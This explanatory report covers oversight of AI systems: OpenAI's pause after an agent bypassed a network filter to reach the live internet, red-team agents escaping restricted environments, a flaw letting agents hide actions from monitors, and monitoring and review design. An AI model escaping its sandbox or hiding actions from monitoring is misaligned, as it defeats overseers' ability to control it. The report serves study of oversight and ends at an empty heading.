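The BrowseComp run was another such incident. The agent was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

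IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI gave a flaw in its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, as its reason for the pause. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption proved false, the safety case no longer supported the other runs either. OpenAI would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking the system again to look for others. It also abandoned training of the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

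OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

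OpenAI's training pause had a trigger, a defined scope and a test for ending it, which makes it a useful model for other organisations. Its weakness was that OpenAI judged its own repairs. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

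### The case for and against a wider pause

An industry-wide pause is a much bigger proposal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

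By September 2026, the heads of two leading developers were calling for slower development, though not a six-month stop. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry needed to "slow down" and submit its models to external evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea. OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

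The argument for slowing down is that models can do more than developers can check. If capabilities grow faster than tests and safeguards improve, developers will be less sure that each new model is safe than they were of the last. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to improve tests and safeguards, as OpenAI did on a small scale in its 11 days. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so supporters want the whole industry to slow down together.

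Some opponents dispute the warnings about AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, accepted the need for caution but said the warnings were "becoming a panic" and that companies should manage the risks themselves. President Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the economic benefits of the AI boom.

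Huang also called the control of autonomous AI "an engineering problem". That may be right, but it is a poor argument against pausing in general, because engineers routinely take machines out of service for repair. It is a stronger argument against a pause with no agreed repair to wait for. The 2023 letter called for safety protocols but did not settle how to judge whether they were good enough.

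Competition is the harder objection. Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment applies to a company that stops alone, and opponents of a slowdown make the same argument about countries when they warn that China could overtake the United States. A joint pause would answer both objections, but only if each party could check that the others had stopped. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify one. Without a way to do so, the case for short pauses tied to a known fault is much stronger than the case for a general moratorium.

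### What experts thought feasible

Governments have other ways to influence what developers do before release. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (March 2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar of RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how the group responded. The three rounds took place online in January and February 2025.

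The experts judged most of the categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

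This panel would probably have rated a compulsory pause poorly. But it had only 24 experts, and their feasibility ratings were partly political forecasts, made more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026 and the calls from Amodei and Altman. The low ratings for mandatory measures are therefore a dated judgement about what could pass and whether it would be desirable. They do not come from any trial of how well audits or standards prevent harm.

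Romanosky and colleagues recommend starting with measures that need no federal action, such as well-designed disclosure programmes. They also suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from liability when they look for dangerous faults in a company's models. Either measure could lead to tests that the developer had not thought to run, but neither would require it to delay a release because of the results.

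## Keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions

Testing before release leaves some faults undiscovered, so RAND's table also includes advice to keep humans in charge of AI decisions in high-risk domains. To follow that advice, an organisation has to work out which decisions need a person, how the person will intervene, and what the person needs in order to do it well.

### Which decisions need a person

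The obvious decisions to leave to people are those that could do severe harm and can't be undone. Anthropic applies roughly this rule to its coding agent, Claude Code. An automated check now approves most of the agent's actions, but the company still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves before they are made, such as those to critical infrastructure or software in live use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

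A person in charge of a high-risk decision has to be able to tell a wrong decision from a right one, so severity alone isn't a sufficient test for which decisions to give to people. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people had outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI had done better.

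Those experiments are several years old, but later results in medicine are similar. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that the doctors improved on the AI alone.

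A person is therefore most useful when they have information that the system lacks. A triage nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while the AI assistant has only the intake notes. If a decision is high-risk but the reviewer has only the same information as the system, the organisation should find the reviewer another source of information or keep AI out of that decision. Some decisions, such as automated trades, happen too fast for anyone to review, so people can only set limits in advance.

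### Approving, supervising or sampling

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect (a *human in the loop*), watch the system act and interrupt when something looks wrong (a *human on the loop*), or review a sample of decisions afterwards.

Approval suits decisions that are rare, serious and able to wait, but it takes the most time and easily becomes a formality. Supervision suits a series of actions whose harm builds up gradually. If an agent starts deleting the wrong files one by one, a supervisor can save most of them, but not if the agent deletes the whole folder with one command.

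Rechecking a random sample of decisions usually happens too late to help the people affected, but it shows roughly how often the system is wrong without much work. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 20 errors. The true error rate is then between about 1.2 and 3.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if the reviewer misses half the errors, the estimate will be half what it should be, so sampled decisions deserve a more careful check than routine approvals get.

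Users may shift from one form of oversight to another without anyone planning it. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether users interrupted the agent at the right moments. An organisation that relies on staff to approve an agent's actions should check that they haven't turned the approval step off.

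### Article 14 and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act includes a list of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is roughly the developer, must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
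- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision.

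The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match could do some of the most damage.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

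These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. As National Law Review explains, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that deadline and postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

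- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery

Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a European hospital with a triage assistant should plan for the earlier date. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14 that organisations can use in the meantime.

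Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could appoint a trained person and give them a stop button, yet still not know whether they would notice the system's errors.

In a 2022 review of 41 policies on government algorithms, the American researcher Ben Green argued that the policies' oversight rules assumed an ability to catch algorithms' mistakes that people mostly lack. He said the rules could do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

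### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine provides much of the best evidence on automation bias, because researchers can plant an error and count how many doctors accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct readings fell from 80 percent when the suggestion was correct to 20 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82 to 46 percent.

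Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations and scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

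If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. To measure the harm from bad advice alone, researchers need to compare people's accuracy when they get it with their accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below its starting level.

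Explanations and sources may not protect people from an AI's mistakes. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when they came with visual explanations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that citations can even make a wrong answer more persuasive. The 46 dermatology doctors in their study answered each question alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

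With the AI's help, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers spoiled. The danger was in the 48 decisions where the doctor had started out right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when a source did seem to support it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, checking that a citation looks relevant is not enough to verify the AI's answer.

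Doctors don't always adopt an AI's mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its error led a pathologist into a mistake in only 12 of them, under the study's strict definition. One possible reason is that the pathologists could look at the tissue themselves, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had only a written case. Errors were also rarer in this trial, at about 2 percent of readings, whereas the planted errors affected half the cases. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

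### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents ask for approval so often that their developers can study users' responses in bulk. According to Help Net Security, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor.

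Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which the testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」*, from the Japanese outlet ITmedia, reports that the refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

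Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0 percent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. But an effect of this kind would have to be very large for 14 percent to be consistent with effective oversight.

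The kind of approval the agent asks for may matter more. ITmedia reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Users may reject many plans because of taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people give more thought to one large question than to a long series of small ones.

Adding reviewers is another common proposal. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou examined 25,264 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that agents submitted to GitHub projects between May and July 2025. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that a single developer both reviewed and fixed the code in 78.9 percent of them. Projects accepted 81.2 percent of changes with a single reviewer and 80.3 percent of those that several people handled. We can't conclude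 from these similar rates whether several people found more faults than one, because the data don't cover what happened after acceptance and the two groups handled different kinds of changes.

### A worked example of human review

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A reviewer spends three minutes on each decision, catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of the correct decisions.

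Without review, 20 of the 1,000 decisions made each day are wrong. The reviewer corrects ten of them but also makes 1 percent of the 980 correct decisions wrong, which adds 9.8 errors. Fifty hours of review therefore reduces the daily number of wrong decisions only from 20 to 19.8.

Now suppose that managers cut the time to 30 seconds and the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors. Review then makes matters worse if the reviewer still overrides 1 percent of correct decisions, and makes almost no difference if the reviewer approves nearly everything. In the last row of the table, staff instead use the time to review the 100 decisions that seem riskiest, for ten minutes each. These decisions contain 12 of the 20 errors, and staff catch 80 percent of those 12.

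| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong at end of day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Three minutes each | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 50 |
| 30 seconds each, overrides 1% of correct decisions | 2 | 9.8 | 27.8 | 8.3 |
| 30 seconds each, overrides 0.2% | 2 | 2 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Ten minutes each on the 100 riskiest | 9.6 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

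Selecting cases for review gives the best result in a third of the original time, but only because the selection found most of the errors. If the system is most often wrong on cases that look routine, the 100 cases rated riskiest will contain few errors, and the time spent reviewing them will be wasted.

The calculation also gives a break-even point. If the system's error rate is *e* and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *f* of correct decisions, the reviewer must catch more than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e* of the errors to reduce the total. In this example, that is 49 percent. If a better version of the system has an error rate of 1 percent, the reviewer must catch more than 99 percent. At error rates below about 1 percent, even a reviewer who catches every error will wrongly override more decisions than they correct. An organisation that upgrades its AI therefore needs to re-examine its reviewers'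 overrides. According to Medical Economics, highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate.

Some errors often do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. If the triage assistant sends a heart attack patient to the back of the queue, the patient may die, whereas a nurse who wrongly moves someone with a sprained ankle forward delays others by a few minutes. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the break-even point falls to about 5 percent, and even the hurried reviewer does more good than harm. Before deciding on review times, a planner has to estimate the ratio between these harms and measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

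### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, including more than 100 children under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

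American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Press accounts differ about what went wrong. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officials who blamed the people who compile target lists. Analysts had missed, or failed to record, new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. The compound had probably been on a list the military had built over decades, so no AI system was needed to find it.

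Later reports said that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg gave AI a larger role. They blamed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

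Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. The head of US Central Command also said that humans kept final authority over what to strike.

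The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The public therefore doesn't know who approved this target, what that person saw or how long they had. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target, but no official answer is public.

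The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left a false record in the database, and a fast, AI-assisted process may then have given others less chance to question it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had shared the work that day, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, although the military had selected many of the targets long before.

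But more time might not have saved the school. A reviewer who consulted the same database as Maven would have found the same wrong entry, however carefully they read it. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school. If the accounts of the stale record are right, the reviewer most needed a source independent of the military's database.

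### Helping reviewers catch more errors

Green's criticism has force, and the evidence shows that many of the usual arrangements for human oversight work badly. It doesn't show that people are incapable of oversight, and a few experiments have tested better arrangements.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in the use of AI. The doctors assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red light with an accuracy score estimated by three other language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice.

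The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and we can't tell from the trial whether the general figure or the light caused it. The light is itself an AI judgement, so if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, it will be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A hospital that copies the design should test it on cases that its own models get wrong.

A second source of information can be simpler than a panel of models. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing military targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That person would then start with a specific reason to doubt the decision. In the hospital, the nurse could take the patient's pulse before reading the assistant's suggested rank, to have their own view to compare it with.

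Reviewers also need to keep the skills they had before the AI arrived. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. The result is still a good reason to schedule regular work without AI, especially if the backup plan is to switch the system off and carry on by hand.

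Probably the most useful way to test reviewers is to do what Anthropic did and insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous case into their ordinary work to see whether anyone stops it. An organisation that does this regularly will learn how often its reviewers catch these cases, including late in a shift, and can shorten sessions or reduce the number of prompts if the rate falls.

Authority is harder to test, but the effort of using it is easy to observe. If a nurse can accept a rank with one click but must write a report and call a senior doctor to change it, the nurse's power to override it is only formal. Managers should make overriding about as easy as approving, and ask for reasons afterwards in a sample of both overrides and approvals.

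### Accountability and appeal

A human reviewer can be useful even without making a system more accurate. Someone refused a bank loan may want a person to consider a circumstance that the system had no field for, give reasons and answer for the result. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and the right to contest them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people will also have to tell those people about the use of AI. Without this notice, few people would know that there was anything to contest.

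Appeals can also reveal errors that routine review misses, because the person affected knows facts that aren't in any database. They work badly for errors in people's favour, which they have no reason to report, and for people who lack the time or knowledge to complain. Appeals also depend on records, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months at minimum, so an organisation that accepts appeals a year after a decision should keep the logs for longer.

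Green's review contains a serious objection to the argument from accountability. A human in the loop can let the company that sold the system and the agency that bought it avoid blame, because they can always point to the reviewer who pressed "approve". Holding that reviewer responsible is fair only if they had the means to know better. At Minab, an officer who had never seen the 2019 note and had minutes to decide would bear less responsibility than the people who set the pace and left the databases unconnected. An organisation should therefore record who decided how much time and information reviewers get, as well as who approved each decision.

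Some decisions leave no time for a formal appeal. A patient in the waiting room can't wait weeks for a review of their triage rank, but they can tell a nurse that their pain is getting worse. The hospital can let this serve as an appeal by telling patients that an AI system helped rank them and requiring the nurse to reassess anyone who asks.

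## Monitoring a system after deployment

Post-deployment monitoring means looking for patterns across many decisions, and for harm that reviewers missed. A nurse who checks an AI system's patient rankings one at a time can't tell that the system has begun to make the same mistake on every shift, or that staff now use it for kinds of patients it was never tested on. Willis and colleagues at RAND called monitoring critical but left open how to do it.

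In 2025, NIST held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. It found few agreed standards, and one participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The project did not test any methods, so it is a better guide to the problems with monitoring than to what works.

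### Deciding what to watch

A hospital with an AI triage assistant has to monitor how people use it, how well it performs and whether anyone comes to harm. Each requires different data.

Usage data show who uses the assistant, for which patients and how often. They might show that the children's ward has started using it, although the hospital tested it only on adults. They won't cover staff who paste patient notes into a chatbot on their own phones, a gap that came up at the NIST workshops.

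Performance is harder to measure. Until the hospital learns how ill a patient was, it has to rely on substitutes, such as the daily share of low ranks or how often nurses change a rank. But a substitute can change for more than one reason. If nurses override the assistant half as often as last month, the assistant may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking its ranks.

To detect harm, the hospital needs records that the assistant never produces: transfers to intensive care, return visits, complaints and deaths. The hospital has to link these to the ranks the patients received. It should also break the results down by age, sex and language, to catch faults that affect only a small group.

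Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations (whether the service stays up), human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The categories overlap, but they are useful for finding gaps in an organization's own list. The hospital's list, for example, does not include security.

Measurements of a deployed system mean little without a baseline and a limit that triggers action. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework based on the experience of Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends choosing measures and safety limits before building anything. It treats the limits as provisional, because only real use can confirm that a system does what its owners wanted.

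One review found that most monitoring focuses on technical measures such as response time, accuracy and *drift*, a gradual change in the data a system receives or in how well it handles them. Fairness, privacy and effects on the organisation get less attention. Participants at the NIST workshops mentioned one likely cause, the "streetlight effect", or the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

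### Logs and who can read them

Most monitoring depends on logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system received, what it produced and what happened next. For the triage assistant, a useful entry would include the software version, the intake note, the suggested rank and the nurse's final choice. For an agent, it would also include every action the agent took and the permissions it had at the time.

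No single organisation holds all of this. The typical division looks something like this:

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Requests and outputs on its own servers, across many customers | What a customer's software did with an output, and what happened to people as a result |
| Company that builds a product on the model | The instructions and documents that its product adds, and the actions the product takes | How the developer trained the model; outcomes at the customer |
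| Deployer, such as a hospital | How staff used each output, and what happened to the patient | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| People affected | The harm | Often, that an AI system was involved |

A serious fault can leave traces in several organisations' data without looking serious in any of them. For example, a hospital might see two unexplained deaths, which is too few to blame on the software, while the developer sees thousands of normal-looking outputs from 50 hospitals and no information about the deaths. They have to combine their data to find the fault, and they are more likely to do so if a contract already specifies who sends what to whom, and how often.

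Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so its developer may not see how it is used. People who run the model on their own computers have to monitor it themselves.

Privacy limits what an organisation can log and share. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because an entry about a 34-year-old woman who arrived at 2:10 a.m. with chest pain would identify her to anyone who knew she was there.

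One alternative is to keep only summaries. Anthropic's Clio tool finds patterns in conversations with Claude and reports them in aggregate. Its developers acknowledge that it cannot definitively establish what a user intended. An investigator could use summaries to see that questions about medicines have doubled, but not to reconstruct what one patient read before taking an overdose.

A workable compromise is to keep full records for a short time under tight access controls, and simple counts for much longer. As soon as someone suspects an incident, they should be able to suspend deletion of the relevant records.

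### The duty in Article 72

The EU's AI Act tries to join up these partial views by giving one party the job of collecting them. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider has to:

- actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, whether the data come from deployers or other sources
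- use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements
- analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, where that is relevant
- base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation

Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 to monitor the system in line with its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. The police and other law-enforcement deployers don't have to hand over sensitive operational data, so a provider may know least about some of the uses with the gravest consequences. Since the duty covers only high-risk systems, in practice it should begin on the postponed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. (Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents.)

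Article 72 requires providers to monitor "actively and systematically", so they can't simply wait for complaints. But it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a time limit for noticing faults, so two providers could both comply while one finds problems in a day and the other in a year.

Makers of medical devices have had monitoring duties for much longer, and their recalls give some idea of what monitoring finds. In a 2025 study, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

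Many of the devices had been on the market for only a few years, so the share of recalls that came in the first year will probably fall as later recalls happen. The number of recalls also depends on how hard people look for faults. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may have faults that nobody has noticed. Even so, a deployer has good reason to monitor a new system most closely in its first months, especially if nobody has tested it on patients.

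### Screening now and reviewing later

A service with millions of users produces far more logs than people can read, so developers use software to search them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement:

1. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screen inputs and outputs while the system is running.
2. Slower and more expensive classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged.
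3. Other monitors periodically search the stored logs for problems that the fast classifiers may be unable to detect.

Only a fast screen can stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models probing the limits of a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An alert alone protects less. In OpenAI's BrowseComp incident, the agent kept running for more than two hours after the alert.

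Later review can find patterns that aren't visible in a single action. An agent that submits a web form may be doing what its user asked. If it has submitted 40 forms on 40 unrelated websites in an afternoon, something has probably gone wrong, but a classifier that judges each submission separately may pass them all.

### One million conversations a day

Screening for rare events produces mostly false alarms, even when the classifier is good. Suppose 10 of a hypothetical chatbot service's 1 million daily conversations are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest would flag about 9 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones each day.

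The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000. Fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are therefore real. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

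When *p* is tiny, the false-flag rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *s*. Raising *s* to 100% would add only one true alert a day, whereas cutting *f* tenfold would remove 900 false ones.

If the service suspended every flagged user, it would punish about 111 innocent people for each harmful conversation it found. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each alert, the reviews would take 84 hours a day. Reviewers would also see more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and few people stay attentive under those conditions.

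A second classifier can take over most of this work. Because it processes about 1,000 conversations instead of a million, it could cost 100 times as much per conversation as the first and still add only about 10 percent to the cost of screening. The table gives daily results for three versions of a two-stage system. In each version, the second stage keeps 90 percent of the harmful conversations it receives.

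| Arrangement | Harmful conversations that reach a person | False alarms that reach a person | Harmful conversations missed | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 84 |
| Second stage lets through 1% of false alarms | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Second stage lets through 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 1.9 | 17 |
| More sensitive first stage (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%); second stage lets through 1% | 8.9 | 100 | 1.1 | 9 |

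In the second row, nearly half the conversations that reach a person are harmful, but the service misses almost twice as many harmful conversations as before. The third row shows the risk of using similar classifiers. If the first one mistakes crime fiction for planning a crime, a second one with similar training may make the same mistake, and will then remove far fewer false alarms than its test results on ordinary conversations would suggest.

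In the last row, the service makes better use of the second stage by having the first stage flag ten times as many conversations. This is practical because the second stage can discard most false alarms using few resources. The service then misses about as few harmful conversations as it did with the original monitor, with a ninth of the human work.

All of this assumes that the service knows its monitor catches 90 percent of harmful conversations. Rechecking a random sample works well for common errors but is impractical for errors this rare. With the original monitor, about one harmful conversation a day is left among 999,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those every day would find one about every three years. Planting realistic test cases is more practical. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 83 and 94 percent, provided that real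 cases resemble the planted ones.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

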